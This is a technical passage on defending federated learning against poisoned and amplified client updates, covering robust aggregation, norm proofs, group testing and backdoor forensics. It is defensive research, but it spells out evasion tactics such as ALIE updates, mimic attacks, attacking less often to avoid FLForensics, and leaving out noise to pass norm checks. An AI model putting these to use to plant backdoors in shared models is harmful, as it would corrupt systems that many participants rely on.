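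Guessing too high also makes the aggregate less accurate. If the server plans for f̂ malicious clients and there are really f, Chen and colleagues show that κ is at least f̂ / (n − f − f̂), and that a combination of known methods comes within a factor of 84 of this bound. With ten clients and no attackers, the bound is 1/9 if the server plans for one malicious client and 2/3 if it plans for four. This loss of accuracy occurs in every round without attackers, unless the honest updates are identical. The medians need no guess, but they also lose accuracy. In the same ten-client case, κ is 2/3 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median.

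Robust aggregation rules can discard the updates of honest clients with rare data. In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent (0.5, 0) and the only client with a rare label sent (−0.1, 0.5). The plain mean is (0.44, 0.05), so the model begins to learn the rare label. Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean all return (0.5, 0). The second parameter stays at zero in this round and every later one, so the model never learns the label, even without an attack. FLTrust also gives the client zero weight if the rare label makes up 10% of the server's data. If it makes up half, the client's trust score is about 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the others.

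Robust aggregation rules can lose a lot of accuracy even when there are no attackers. In the FedIF tests, Krum reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only clean clients, compared with 62.5% for FedAvg. *AGRAMPLIFIER* (Gong, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses "fidelity" to mean the accuracy a rule keeps without attackers. It reports that reducing each update to its most prominent entries before applying existing rules raised fidelity by 39% on average over seven datasets. A gain that large suggests the unmodified rules had lost a good deal of accuracy.

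*Fixing by Mixing* tests a "mimic" attack, in which malicious clients copy one honest client's update, so every update the server receives is one an honest client could have sent. Four of 17 clients did this on MNIST with very uneven data. Accuracy was 98.0% without malicious clients. Under the attack, it was 96.9% with the geometric median, 89.8% with the trimmed mean, 86.8% with Krum and 64.0% with the coordinate-wise median.

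### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Large differences between honest clients also help an attacker who does not amplify. In an example from the documentation of *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for one parameter, so their mean is 4. A malicious client sends −4. Trimming one value at each end removes the −4 and the 7 and leaves an average of 2.5, which is only slightly closer to 4 than the plain mean of 2. If the attacker sent −400, the plain mean would be −97 but the trimmed mean would still be 2.5, so trimming prevents the extra damage from amplification but not most of the error caused by the original −4.

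Bucketing is one of two methods that reduce the differences between updates before the server applies an aggregation rule. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into small groups, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages, which vary less than single updates. However, each malicious client can spoil a whole bucket. With ten clients in buckets of two, three malicious clients can spoil three of the five averages. Under the condition that Zhang and colleagues list, Krum can tolerate three malicious clients among ten without bucketing, but only one with buckets of two.

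*Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which has no random step. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies an aggregation rule. In the ten-client example, the nine closest updates to any honest update are the honest ones, so every honest update becomes (0.5, 0). The amplified update becomes (0.56, 0.46), because the server averages it with eight honest updates. The trimmed mean of the mixed updates is exactly (0.5, 0). Mixing helps Krum in particular, because Krum otherwise builds the new model from a single client's data.

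If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing guarantees a new coefficient of at most

8f × (κ + 1) / (n − f)

Mixing lowers the proven bound for Krum from 6.1 to 0.57 when 1% of clients are malicious, but raises it from 6.8 to 6.9 when 10% are. It can also do slight harm in small groups. In the four-client example from *ByzFL*, it moves the trimmed mean from 2.5 to 2.2, further from the honest mean of 4.

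The measured gains were much larger than these bounds suggest. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks in the MNIST test, where four of the 17 clients were malicious. The accuracy for each attack is the highest reached during training.

| Worst accuracy over five attacks (%) | Rule alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
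| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Krum's 10.2% accuracy, no better than random guessing, was measured under the "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) attack. In this attack, malicious clients send the mean of the honest updates, shifted by a small number of standard deviations in every parameter. These updates fall within the spread of the honest ones. If the attackers all send the same vector, the copies are also at distance zero from one another, which lowers their Krum scores.

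### What the benchmarks found

*ByzFL* is a software library for testing robust rules. It includes ten rules, four preparatory steps such as mixing and clipping, and versions of ALIE and another attack that search for the most damaging strength. González and colleagues do not rank the rules. For each number of malicious clients and each level of data skew, the library runs all the chosen attacks and reports the worst result, so a rule cannot look good because of one favourable attack. In their example, with ten honest clients, two malicious ones and very uneven data, the trimmed mean performed well against optimised ALIE but poorly against two other attacks. However, like the test of mixing, the library uses the highest accuracy reached during each run, so a model ruined by one amplified update in the last round would still get a good result.

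Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data skew, and had developed none of the defences themselves. The table shows their results, averaged over the relevant settings and rounded. The attack success figures are for data poisoning, mostly backdoors.

| Average result (%) | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST, similar data | Same, non-IID data | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
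|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 73 | 52 | 57 | 77 | 58 |
| Krum | 71 | 46 | 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Multi-Krum | 68 | 47 | 65 | 33 | 9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 89 | 56 | 69 | 42 | 55 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 62 |
| Geometric median | 74 | 45 | 67 | 63 | 52 |
| Centred clipping | 79 | 55 | 62 | 74 | 60 |
| Krum with bucketing | 49 | 28 | 41 | 81 | 63 |
| FLTrust | 94 | 90 | 72 | 19 | 46 |

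On MNIST with non-IID data, Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did worse than the plain mean. FLTrust was the only rule in the table that performed well in that setting, but its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Bucketing improved Krum's worst result in *Fixing by Mixing* but made Krum worse in every column of this table, possibly because there were too many malicious clients for the number of buckets.

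Krum and Multi-Krum were the best rules against data poisoning on CIFAR-10, even though they were mediocre against tampered updates. They leave out whole updates, so a rejected backdoor update has no influence. Centred clipping lets every client move the aggregate a little, and the geometric median does not exclude any client outright either. In the theory above, a rule succeeds if its result is close to the honest mean, but a backdoor may need only a small shift.

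The closest result for amplified updates is the benchmark's test of model replacement, the scaled backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy, averaged over the defences, from 95.1% without an attack to 69.9%, the largest drop caused by any of the seven data-poisoning attacks. Its backdoor worked on 58.4% of the triggered images. BadNets, which only poisons the training data, left accuracy at 94.2%, but its backdoor worked more often, at 73.3%. BadNets also succeeded more often on CIFAR-10, at 74.2% compared with 57.3%. This may be partly because BadNets needs less tuning. Zhang and colleagues do not report these results separately for each defence, so they do not show which rule works best against amplification.

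### How rules and detectors compare

| | Robust aggregation rules | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Server data | None, except for FLTrust | None for norm checks, clean examples for scores based on loss |
| Computation | From sorting each parameter's values to comparing every pair of clients | From one norm per client to thousands of model evaluations |
| Guarantees | A proven limit on the error, if few enough clients are malicious | Mostly test results |
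| Honest clients with rare data | Lose influence without any warning | May cause false alarms, which the server can review |
| Naming a client | Not reliably | Possible, with some false alarms |
| Malicious majority | Fails without server data | Comparisons between clients fail, but tests on server data can work |

In a timing test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that Krum, Multi-Krum and the two medians took between 15 and 53 times as long as the plain mean. The mean is so fast that these rules are still practical for a small model. DnC, the outlier detector compared with FLTracer earlier, took 735 times as long as the mean, and DeepSight, which examines each client's model in detail, took 1.7 million times as long. Krum's running time grows with the square of the number of clients, so it is more practical for a group of ten hospitals than for a network of ten thousand phones.

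Hu and colleagues object that FLTrust's clean dataset is hard to obtain and conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. Some detectors need very little data, though, and *FedGraM*'s server holds only one example per class. It runs these examples through each client's model, measures how well the model's inner layers separate the classes, and removes the 30% of models that separate them worst. In *FedGraM*'s own tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, raising the malicious share from 5% to 15% cut the trimmed mean's accuracy under ALIE from 65.6% to 48.8%, while FedGraM's accuracy stayed between 72.5% and 73.9%. But if 5% of the clients in a round are malicious, at least five out of six removed clients are honest, so removal does not show that a client is malicious.

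A server with trusted data can tolerate a malicious majority of clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one honest client. The server measures the loss of each client's model on the trusted data, splits the losses into two groups with k-means, and averages the models in the low-loss group. In the ten-client example, an honest client's model has a loss of at most 0.13 and the amplified model has a loss of 8, so the split would be clear even if nine clients amplified their gradients.

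If the server keeps only the model that performs best on its trusted data, that model is at least as good on that data as every honest client's model. This guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted data, and a model with a backdoor can still be accepted if the backdoor leaves the measured loss unchanged. The method also assumes that every client takes part in every round and that clients have similar data. Like other methods that use k-means, it excludes at least one client even when all of them are honest.

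In the *SoK* benchmark, as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy under tampered updates fell by about 35% for Krum and about 1% for FLTrust. FLTrust weakened noticeably against data poisoning, however.

In the FedMAST experiments described earlier, the detector suppressed an amplified backdoor that the trimmed mean let through, but it also rejected many honest updates. The trimmed mean drops some values from updates but never rejects a whole update.

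### Combining them

A server can use a rule to protect each round and a detector to investigate clients over a longer period:

1. Record the norm of every update as it arrives and, if the server has validation data, the update's cosine similarity to the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
2. Clip updates that exceed the round's limit.
3. Mix the clipped updates if the clients' data differ a lot, then aggregate them with a robust rule.
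4. Use the recorded numbers from many rounds to decide which clients to investigate.

Clipping updates before trimming them protects the server when it has underestimated the number of malicious clients. In the case above, two clients sent (1, 4) and the server trimmed one value at each end, which gave a loss of 0.227. If the server first clips both updates to the median norm, the loss is 0.152.

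The server has to compute the numbers in step 1 from the raw updates, because every later step obscures the amplification. Clipping reduces the amplified update's norm from 4.12 to 0.51, and mixing without clipping reduces it to 0.72. With the plain mean, the tenth client's leave-one-out score is −0.056 when it amplifies and −0.022 when it does not. After clipping, the amplified update scores −0.021, so the score no longer shows any amplification. With Krum or the coordinate-wise median, removing any one of the ten clients leaves the aggregate at (0.5, 0), so all ten score zero and the server cannot use the scores to divide payments among them.

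A robust aggregate can improve other scores when it replaces the mean as their reference. Amplification raises the tenth client's cosine similarity to the plain mean, but its similarity to the coordinate-wise median is 0.24 for any amplification factor, while every honest client's is at least 0.98. The median is therefore a better reference than the mean when the server has no validation data and most clients are honest.

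The rule can also make an honest client look more suspicious over time. Suppose each client's training moves the model halfway to the values that best fit its own data, and the server uses the coordinate-wise median in the rare-label example. After three rounds, the model is at (0.875, 0). The nine common-label clients now send updates with norm 0.06, because the model already fits their data well. The rare-label client sends (−0.54, 0.5), because the model has moved away from its best value for the first parameter and hasn't moved in the second. The norm is 0.73, almost twelve times the median norm, so a norm check would flag the client. Under the plain mean, the ratio would be about half as large. Scoring the update on each label separately would show that the alarm is false, as long as the validation data include the rare label.

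## Detection when the server cannot see individual updates

All the per-client scores described so far use the client's own update. Many federated systems hide that update from the server because it can reveal the client's training data. Suppose a client trains a linear model on a single example. The gradient for the weights is the prediction error times the example's inputs, and the gradient for the constant term is the error alone, so the server can recover the inputs exactly by dividing the first by the second. Larger models and batches make this harder, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from gradients.

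### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | What the server receives |
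|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.1) | + (3, −2) | + (−1, 5) | – | (2.5, 3.1) |
| B | (0.5, 0) | − (3, −2) | – | + (4, 1) | (1.5, 3) |
| C | (1, 4) | – | − (−1, 5) | − (4, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| Sum | (2, 4.1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 4.1) |

The server gets the correct sum, but the amplifying client's masked vector is the shortest of the three. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, and masks that make every possible masked vector equally likely. They also let the remaining clients reconstruct the masks of clients that disconnect.

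The server can still measure the norm of the mean. In the ten-client example, this is 0.68 when the tenth client amplifies its update, while no honest update is longer than 0.51. At least one client must therefore have sent a longer update, but the server can't identify which. The norm would not reveal an update of (−5, 0) from the tenth client, because the mean would then have a norm of only 0.05. Gradient attribution scores add up, so the server can also compute their total, but not each client's score.

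*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and does not stop clients from sending malformed updates. It describes zero-knowledge proofs as a complement, which let the server verify a statement about hidden data without learning anything else.

### Proving that an update is short enough

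RoFL adds a proof of this kind to secure aggregation:

1. The client commits to every entry of its update. The server cannot read a committed value, and the client cannot change it later.
2. The client proves that each entry lies within an allowed range.
3. It proves that the squares of the entries add up to less than the square of the norm limit.
4. The server checks the proofs. If one fails, it discards the update and flags the client.

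Step 2 is necessary because the numbers wrap around. If they wrapped around at 101, for example, the system would store the square of an entry of 45 as 5 instead of 2,025. A huge update could then appear short.

The server can set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the norms that clients report. It doesn't need to verify these reports if most clients are honest, and Lycklama and colleagues argue that a norm reveals little private information. In the ten-client example, the limit would be 0.76, so the tenth client could still amplify its update about 1.9 times. A client that knows the limit will shorten its update to fit and produce a valid proof, so norm proofs block strong amplification but rarely identify the client attempting it.

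Lycklama and colleagues tested norm limits against a client that multiplied its update by 30 on handwritten digits or by 100 on CIFAR-10. Without a limit, the client planted a backdoor in a single round. Limits of 4 and 5 prevented this, even when the client adapted its update to them. But a client that took part in every round could slowly plant a backdoor for rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style. With the median-based limit, the backdoor worked on half of its targets after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Backdoors for common inputs worked on less than 10% of their targets, but adding an artificial pattern to those inputs made the attack succeed. These results support the earlier explanation of why studies of clipping disagree.

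The proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. For 262,000 parameters, a client with 16 processor cores needed 157 seconds to create one, and a weaker machine needed 514 seconds. Each client sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without encryption. The table shows the resources used to train a model with 273,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 with 48 clients.

| Method | Computation per round (seconds) | Accuracy |
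|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | 21 | 86% |
| With norm proofs | 2,250 (estimate) | 85% |
| With norm proofs on compressed updates | 208 | 82% |
| With proofs that limit single entries, checked on a random sample | 131 | 85% |

The last method is the fastest, but it limits the largest entry instead of the norm. In an update with 262,000 parameters, the norm can be 512 times the limit on each entry. The random sample can also miss an attack that enlarges only a few entries. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) instead checks the norm probabilistically, and bounds the chance that an update exceeding the norm limit by a given amount will pass.

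RoFL's overhead grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At 157 seconds per 262,000 parameters, one proof for the 1.2-billion-parameter language model trained with Gauntlet would take more than eight days.

Other systems differ mainly in how clients share the work. In EIFFeL, each client splits its update into secret shares, and the other clients check them together. This allows checks other than norm limits, but *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that communication grows with the square of the number of clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with two versions of ACORN. ACORN-detect uses smaller proofs than RoFL but, like RoFL, must abandon the aggregation when it detects a cheating client. ACORN-robust removes cheating clients and continues, but with 1,000 clients it needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for each sum.

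Armadillo also removes clients with invalid proofs, but needs only three rounds of messages. Each client encrypts its update with a short key. The server adds the encrypted updates, and a committee of clients helps it recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. Most of the difference was time spent waiting for replies. Ma and colleagues tested models with only about 1,000 to 16,000 parameters and consider large language models out of scope.

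### Finding clients through overlapping groups

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, let the server see the sums of small, overlapping groups. They adapted the idea from group testing, which can find infected people by testing mixed samples instead of testing everyone separately. A grid of nine clients shows how it works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
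| Row 2 | Client 4 | Client 5 | Client 6 |
| Row 3 | Client 7 | Client 8 | Client 9 |

Nine clients are numbered along the rows of a 3 × 3 grid. Each row and each column forms a group, so the server receives six sums. If client 6 sends (1, 4) and the others send (0.5, 0), the mean update has a norm of 1.49 in row 2 and column 3, and 0.5 in the other four groups. Only client 6 belongs to both groups with the larger norm. No combination of the six sums isolates fewer than three clients, so the privacy is the same as with secure aggregation among three clients.

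Grouping makes weak amplification harder to detect. If client 6 multiplied an honest update by 1.5, the update's norm would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, but the mean update in each of its groups would have a norm of only 0.58.

Group tests can also be wrong, so FedGT's decoder calculates how well each possible set of malicious clients explains the results. If each test has a 5% chance of error, the results above are 361 times as likely if only client 6 is malicious as if only client 5 is. With two malicious clients, the answer may be ambiguous. Clients 1 and 6 would contaminate the same rows and columns as clients 3 and 4. If clients 1, 5 and 9 were all malicious, every group would test positive and the server could not clear anyone.

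The experiments placed 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, which gave the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients. The server tested each group's model on 100 validation examples, compared the models' final layers, and treated the best-performing cluster of groups as clean. It did this once during training, which used about as much communication as two ordinary rounds.

In a test on CIFAR-10, five clients labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. The rate was 25% with a private version of the geometric median. FedGT reduced it to 18% when it flagged only the estimated number of malicious clients, and to 5% when it flagged every client above a threshold. On a dataset of skin lesions, FedGT sometimes did better than a server given the exact list of malicious clients, because it also removed honest clients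 whose unusual data harmed the model.

Xhemrishi and colleagues did not test amplification, which they consider unrealistic among organisations such as banks and hospitals. They assume that malicious clients have bad data but follow the training procedure. A client that controls its update could send an unamplified version during the group test and an amplified one afterwards. To prevent this, the server would have to repeat the test and make clients commit to one update for every sum in a round.

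### Scoring clients from group and round totals

Quality Inference (QI) scores clients using only the model's performance after each round. It was designed for systems that select a different random set of clients each time. As Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, describe it, the server applies two rules:

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its clients gain a point and the previous round's clients lose one.
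- If a round does not improve the model, its clients lose a point.

Suppose accuracy rises by 4 percentage points in one round and 6 in the next, then falls by 2. The first round's clients lose a point, the second round's gain one, and the third round's lose one. Honest clients share the blame when they are in the same round as a malicious client, but over many rounds they are grouped with different clients. An amplifying client can gain points if its longer update improves the model, as amplifying an honest update did in the ten-client example.

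QI does not work directly when every client takes part in every round, because the set of participants never changes. *Detect & Score* therefore applies QI's comparisons to FedGT's groups, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds. It also repeats FedGT's test over many rounds. The table gives the F1 score when five of 15 clients shifted all their labels by one. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection.

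| F1 score | QI, many rounds | FedGT, many rounds | FedGT, one round | Cosine similarity, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The combined method did best when the data were uneven, although its score on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.72 with a single attacker. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, it also ranked clients by label quality better than leave-one-out scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.61. None of the attackers amplified their updates.

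Testing in many rounds may weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so the server can combine sums from different rounds. If it sees the sum for each possible group of three out of four clients, it can add the four sums, divide by three to get the total for all four clients, and subtract one of the sums to recover a single client's model. *Detect & Score* leaves the design of safer groups for future work.

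### Scores that clients compute

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, avoid group sums entirely. After each round, a client knows the old model M₀, the new model M and its own weighted update U. It can therefore measure the performance v of M₀ + U, the old model with only its own update, and of M − U, the new model without it. Their Fair-Private score starts from

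½ × [v(M) − v(M − U)] + ½ × [v(M₀ + U) − v(M₀)]

The first bracket is the leave-one-out score, and the second is the gain from adding the client alone. The server rescales the results so that they add up to v(M).

If performance is the fall in loss, the amplifying client in the ten-client example scores −0.0075 and the honest clients score 0.034 to 0.038. These equal the second-order corrected scores, as they always do before rescaling when the loss is quadratic. But each client reports its own score, so the amplifying client could falsely report a higher one.

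The Everybody-Else score removes this opportunity. Each client reports how much all the others contribute, and the server scores each client using only the other clients' reports. This makes the scores much more similar. In the example, the amplifying client receives 9.8% of the total and each honest client about 10%. The amplifying client can still cheat indirectly by falsely reporting that the others contributed nothing, which lowers their scores and, after rescaling, raises its own share to 11.1%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can lower one another's scores and suggest replacing the sum of the reports with a median.

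With nine clients and uneven CIFAR-10 data, both new scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with round-by-round Shapley values, compared with 0.68 for leave-one-out scores. With 15 clients, the correlations were about 0.86 for the new scores and about 0.43 for leave-one-out scores. In a separate test with one client that trained on wrong labels, both new scores ranked that client last more often than leave-one-out scores did. The method assumes that clients train honestly and lie only about scores. Every client also needs the test data, so an attacker could tailor its update to that data.

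| Method | What the server can do about an amplifying client | Privacy given up | Number of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm proofs | Block updates above the limit, and identify clients with invalid proofs | Very little, though RoFL's median also needs each client's norm | 48 in RoFL's training tests, 1,000 in Armadillo's simulations |
| FedGT | Identify the client, if enough groups are clean | Sums of four clients out of 15, or six out of 30 | Designed for fewer than 50 |
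| QI with FedGT's groups | Score the client, and possibly identify it after many rounds | Group sums, with a greater risk over many rounds | Tested with 15 |
| Fair-Private and Everybody-Else | Score the client, if reports are truthful | Performance measurements, but no updates or group sums | Tested with 4 to 15 |

### Noise added for differential privacy

Even a sum of updates can reveal something about a client. Differential privacy limits this by adding enough random noise that the result would look almost the same without any one client. The amount of noise needed depends on how much a single client can change the sum, so the system first has to clip every update.

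Clipping updates limits amplification only if the server can enforce it. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip the hidden updates itself, so it needs proofs that every update is within the limit.

The effect of noise on detection depends on who adds it. If the server sees the individual updates and adds noise only to their aggregate, it can compute accurate scores first. However, the privacy guarantee does not cover those scores, so publishing them or basing payments on them could reveal information about clients' data.

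Every score becomes less reliable if clients add noise to their updates before sending them. With a clipping limit of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added to every parameter by each client, an honest client's gradient attribution score of 0.5 in the ten-client example would be negative about 16% of the time. Averaging over 100 rounds would reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, but an attacker could do a lot of damage by then. Lycklama and colleagues warn that hiding individual updates with noise alone often makes the model much less useful.

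The noise can also hide amplification from a norm check. In a model with 262,000 parameters, noise of this size has a norm of about 256, while the clipped update has a norm of at most 0.5. A malicious client could leave out the noise and send an update 512 times longer than the limit, which would have about the same norm as an honest client's noisy update. To rule this out, the client would have to prove that it clipped its update before adding noise and that it generated the noise correctly.

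## Using individual predictions to find the responsible clients

A backdoor can pass every check during training and be discovered only after deployment, for example when someone notices that the model has labelled a green car as a bird. The server can then estimate which clients' updates caused that prediction. Those clients may or may not have amplified their updates.

### How FLForensics works

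At NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, Jia and colleagues presented FLForensics, a method for this kind of investigation. It has six steps:

1. During training, the server saves the global model and the clients' updates at regular checkpoints, by default every tenth round.
2. After deployment, someone reports an input that the model gets wrong. The wrong answer is the target label, "bird" in this case.
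3. At each checkpoint, the server computes the gradient of the saved model's loss on the reported input, using the target label as if it were correct. It uses this gradient to give every client an influence score.
4. The server computes a second score in the same way for a non-target input, which it also labels "bird". An image of random pixels will do.
5. It clusters the clients by their two scores with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that does not need the number of clusters in advance.
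6. It treats every cluster with a positive average influence score as suspect, then uses the second score to decide which suspect clusters to flag.

The influence score is the gradient attribution score for a single input, added up over the checkpoints as in TracIn:

influence score of client i = −Σ step size × ⟨gradient on the reported input, update of client i⟩

The sum covers the checkpoints at which client i took part. A positive score means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

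### Why the server needs a second input

An honest client whose data contain many birds can also get a high influence score, because training on those data makes the model more likely to classify any image, including the green car, as a bird.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The first makes "bird" more likely for every image, and the second makes it more likely only for green cars. If the two have equal effects, a client's influence score for a green car is the sum of the two entries in its update, and its score for a random image is just the first entry. The table shows 100 clients at one checkpoint.

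| Clients | Update | Score for the green car | Score for a random image | Ratio of second score to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 malicious | (0.05, 0.45) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10 honest, with many birds | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70 honest, with few birds | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | Not needed |

The first score clears the 70 clients with few birds, but only the ratio separates the other two groups, because the malicious clients' updates hardly affect the random image. FLForensics compares each suspect cluster's ratio with the ratio for all suspect clusters combined, which is 0.4 here. It flags clusters at or below that value, which identifies the malicious clients and clears the honest ones.

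This rule always flags at least one suspect cluster, because the lowest ratio cannot be above the combined ratio. If nobody had attacked and the model had mistaken a car for a bird, the ten honest clients with many birds might form the only suspect cluster. Their ratio would then equal the combined ratio, and the server would flag all ten.

Jia and colleagues describe a preliminary check for such cases. If every suspect cluster has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the server treats the answer as an ordinary mistake. In a test with 50 inputs of each kind, this check correctly classified 96% of backdoor inputs and 98% of ordinary mistakes.

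If a client does not belong to any cluster, the server judges it by its own ratio. The published rule does not require such a client to have a positive influence score. An isolated honest client with scores of −0.1 and 0.1 would have a ratio of −1, so the server would flag it even though its updates made the wrong answer less likely.

### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues prove two results about these scores. Malicious clients and honest clients with many examples of the target label have influence scores at least as high as those of the other honest clients. The second score minus the first is also no larger for a malicious client than for any honest one. The proofs rely on several assumptions:

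- The loss is locally linear, so that it changes in a straight line over the full length of a client's update.
- The server selects all clients at every checkpoint.
- The non-target input is a real example of the target label, not a random image.
- At every checkpoint, a malicious update lowers the loss on the target input at least as much as any honest update, and lowers the loss on the non-target input no more than any honest update.
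- Honest clients with many examples of the target label lower the loss on the target input at least as much as other honest clients.

The assumption about malicious updates already includes most of the conclusion, and it is stricter than the method needs. In the example above, the malicious clients make "bird" slightly more likely for the random image, while the honest clients with few birds make it less likely. This violates the assumption, but the ratio test still works.

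Local linearity is least plausible for amplified updates, as the update (1, 4) in the original ten-client example showed. The theorems also prove only that one score is at least as high as another, so the gap may be too small for clustering to find. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice and rely on experiments for those cases.

### Results on five datasets

The main experiments had 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious and attacked in every round. The experiments on ImageNet-Fruits, a set of fruit photographs, had 40 clients, eight of them malicious. In the scaling attack, malicious clients trained on images with a trigger and multiplied their updates by a factor, which was 1 by default, meaning no amplification. The ALIE attack used the same triggers but designed the updates to resemble honest ones, and the edge-case attack mislabelled unusual inputs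 without adding a trigger.

Each cell in the table gives the share of clients that FLForensics classified correctly, the share of honest clients it flagged, and the share of malicious clients it missed.

| Accuracy / false positives / false negatives (%) | Scaling, factor 1 | ALIE | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 0 / 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
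| MNIST | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 98 / 2.5 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 97 / 3.8 / 0 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 3.1 / 12.5 |

FLForensics made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 settings. Without the second input, it flagged ten of the 80 honest clients on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack. These were probably the clients with many examples of the target label, since the researchers had divided the clients into ten groups, each with a larger share of one label.

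Defences that work during training did much worse in the same setting. The backdoor worked on 68% of the triggered images under FedAvg, 93% with the coordinate-wise median and 95% with the trimmed mean. *FLDetector*'s method missed 85% of the malicious clients and flagged 54% of the honest ones. FLForensics starts from an input known to trigger the backdoor, an advantage that detectors running during training don't have.

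FLForensics's results changed little when 40% of the clients were malicious: it missed 5% of them and had no false positives. With more uneven data, it missed 15% of the malicious clients. It still made no errors when the server selected only a tenth of the clients per round, but for that test the server saved every round.

An attacker can evade FLForensics by attacking less often, but this weakens the backdoor. When malicious clients had a 50% chance of attacking in each round, FLForensics missed 10% of them and the backdoor worked on 55% of triggered images. When the chance was 20%, it missed 35% of them and the backdoor worked on 20% of triggered images. With a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels, the backdoor almost never worked, and FLForensics missed every malicious client and flagged ten honest ones. The ratio rule would produce this result if the honest clients with many examples of the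 target label formed the only suspect cluster.

FLForensics does not work against attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs. In such an attack, the misclassified input is no more closely tied to the malicious clients than any other input, so the second score does not help identify those clients.

### What amplification does to these scores

On CIFAR-10, FLForensics found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones at scaling factors of 0.5, 1, 5, 15 and 40. In these experiments, the server rescaled every update to length 1 before scoring it, which cancels the factor, so amplification could affect the scores only by changing the global model. The test therefore shows that an attacker can't avoid detection by changing the factor, but it doesn't show that the score can detect amplification.

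Without the rescaling, multiplying an update by ten multiplies both of the client's scores by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the 20 malicious clients in the example did this, their scores would be 5 and 0.5, and their ratio would still be 0.1. The combined ratio would fall from 0.4 to 0.14, so the server would still flag them. If an honest client with many birds multiplied its update by ten, its ratio would stay at 1, and the server would clear it. To find that client, the server needs the norms of the original updates.

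Amplification also lets a single client establish a backdoor in one round if its factor is large enough, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed. Jia and colleagues did not test this attack. They tested no malicious shares below 10% because they considered attacks by so few clients ineffective. With their settings, a cluster must have at least seven members, so a lone attacker can't form one. If the honest clients with many birds then made up the only suspect cluster, the ratio in the preliminary check would be near 1, and the server would dismiss the backdoor as an ordinary mistake. If the server skipped that check, it would flag the attacker along with all ten honest clients.

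The server may not have saved the relevant update. If it saves updates from one round in ten and the attacker does not know which rounds, a one-round attack has a 90% chance of occurring in a round that is not saved. A simple remedy is to save every update that fails the norm check, whatever the round.

### Tracing active neurons to clients

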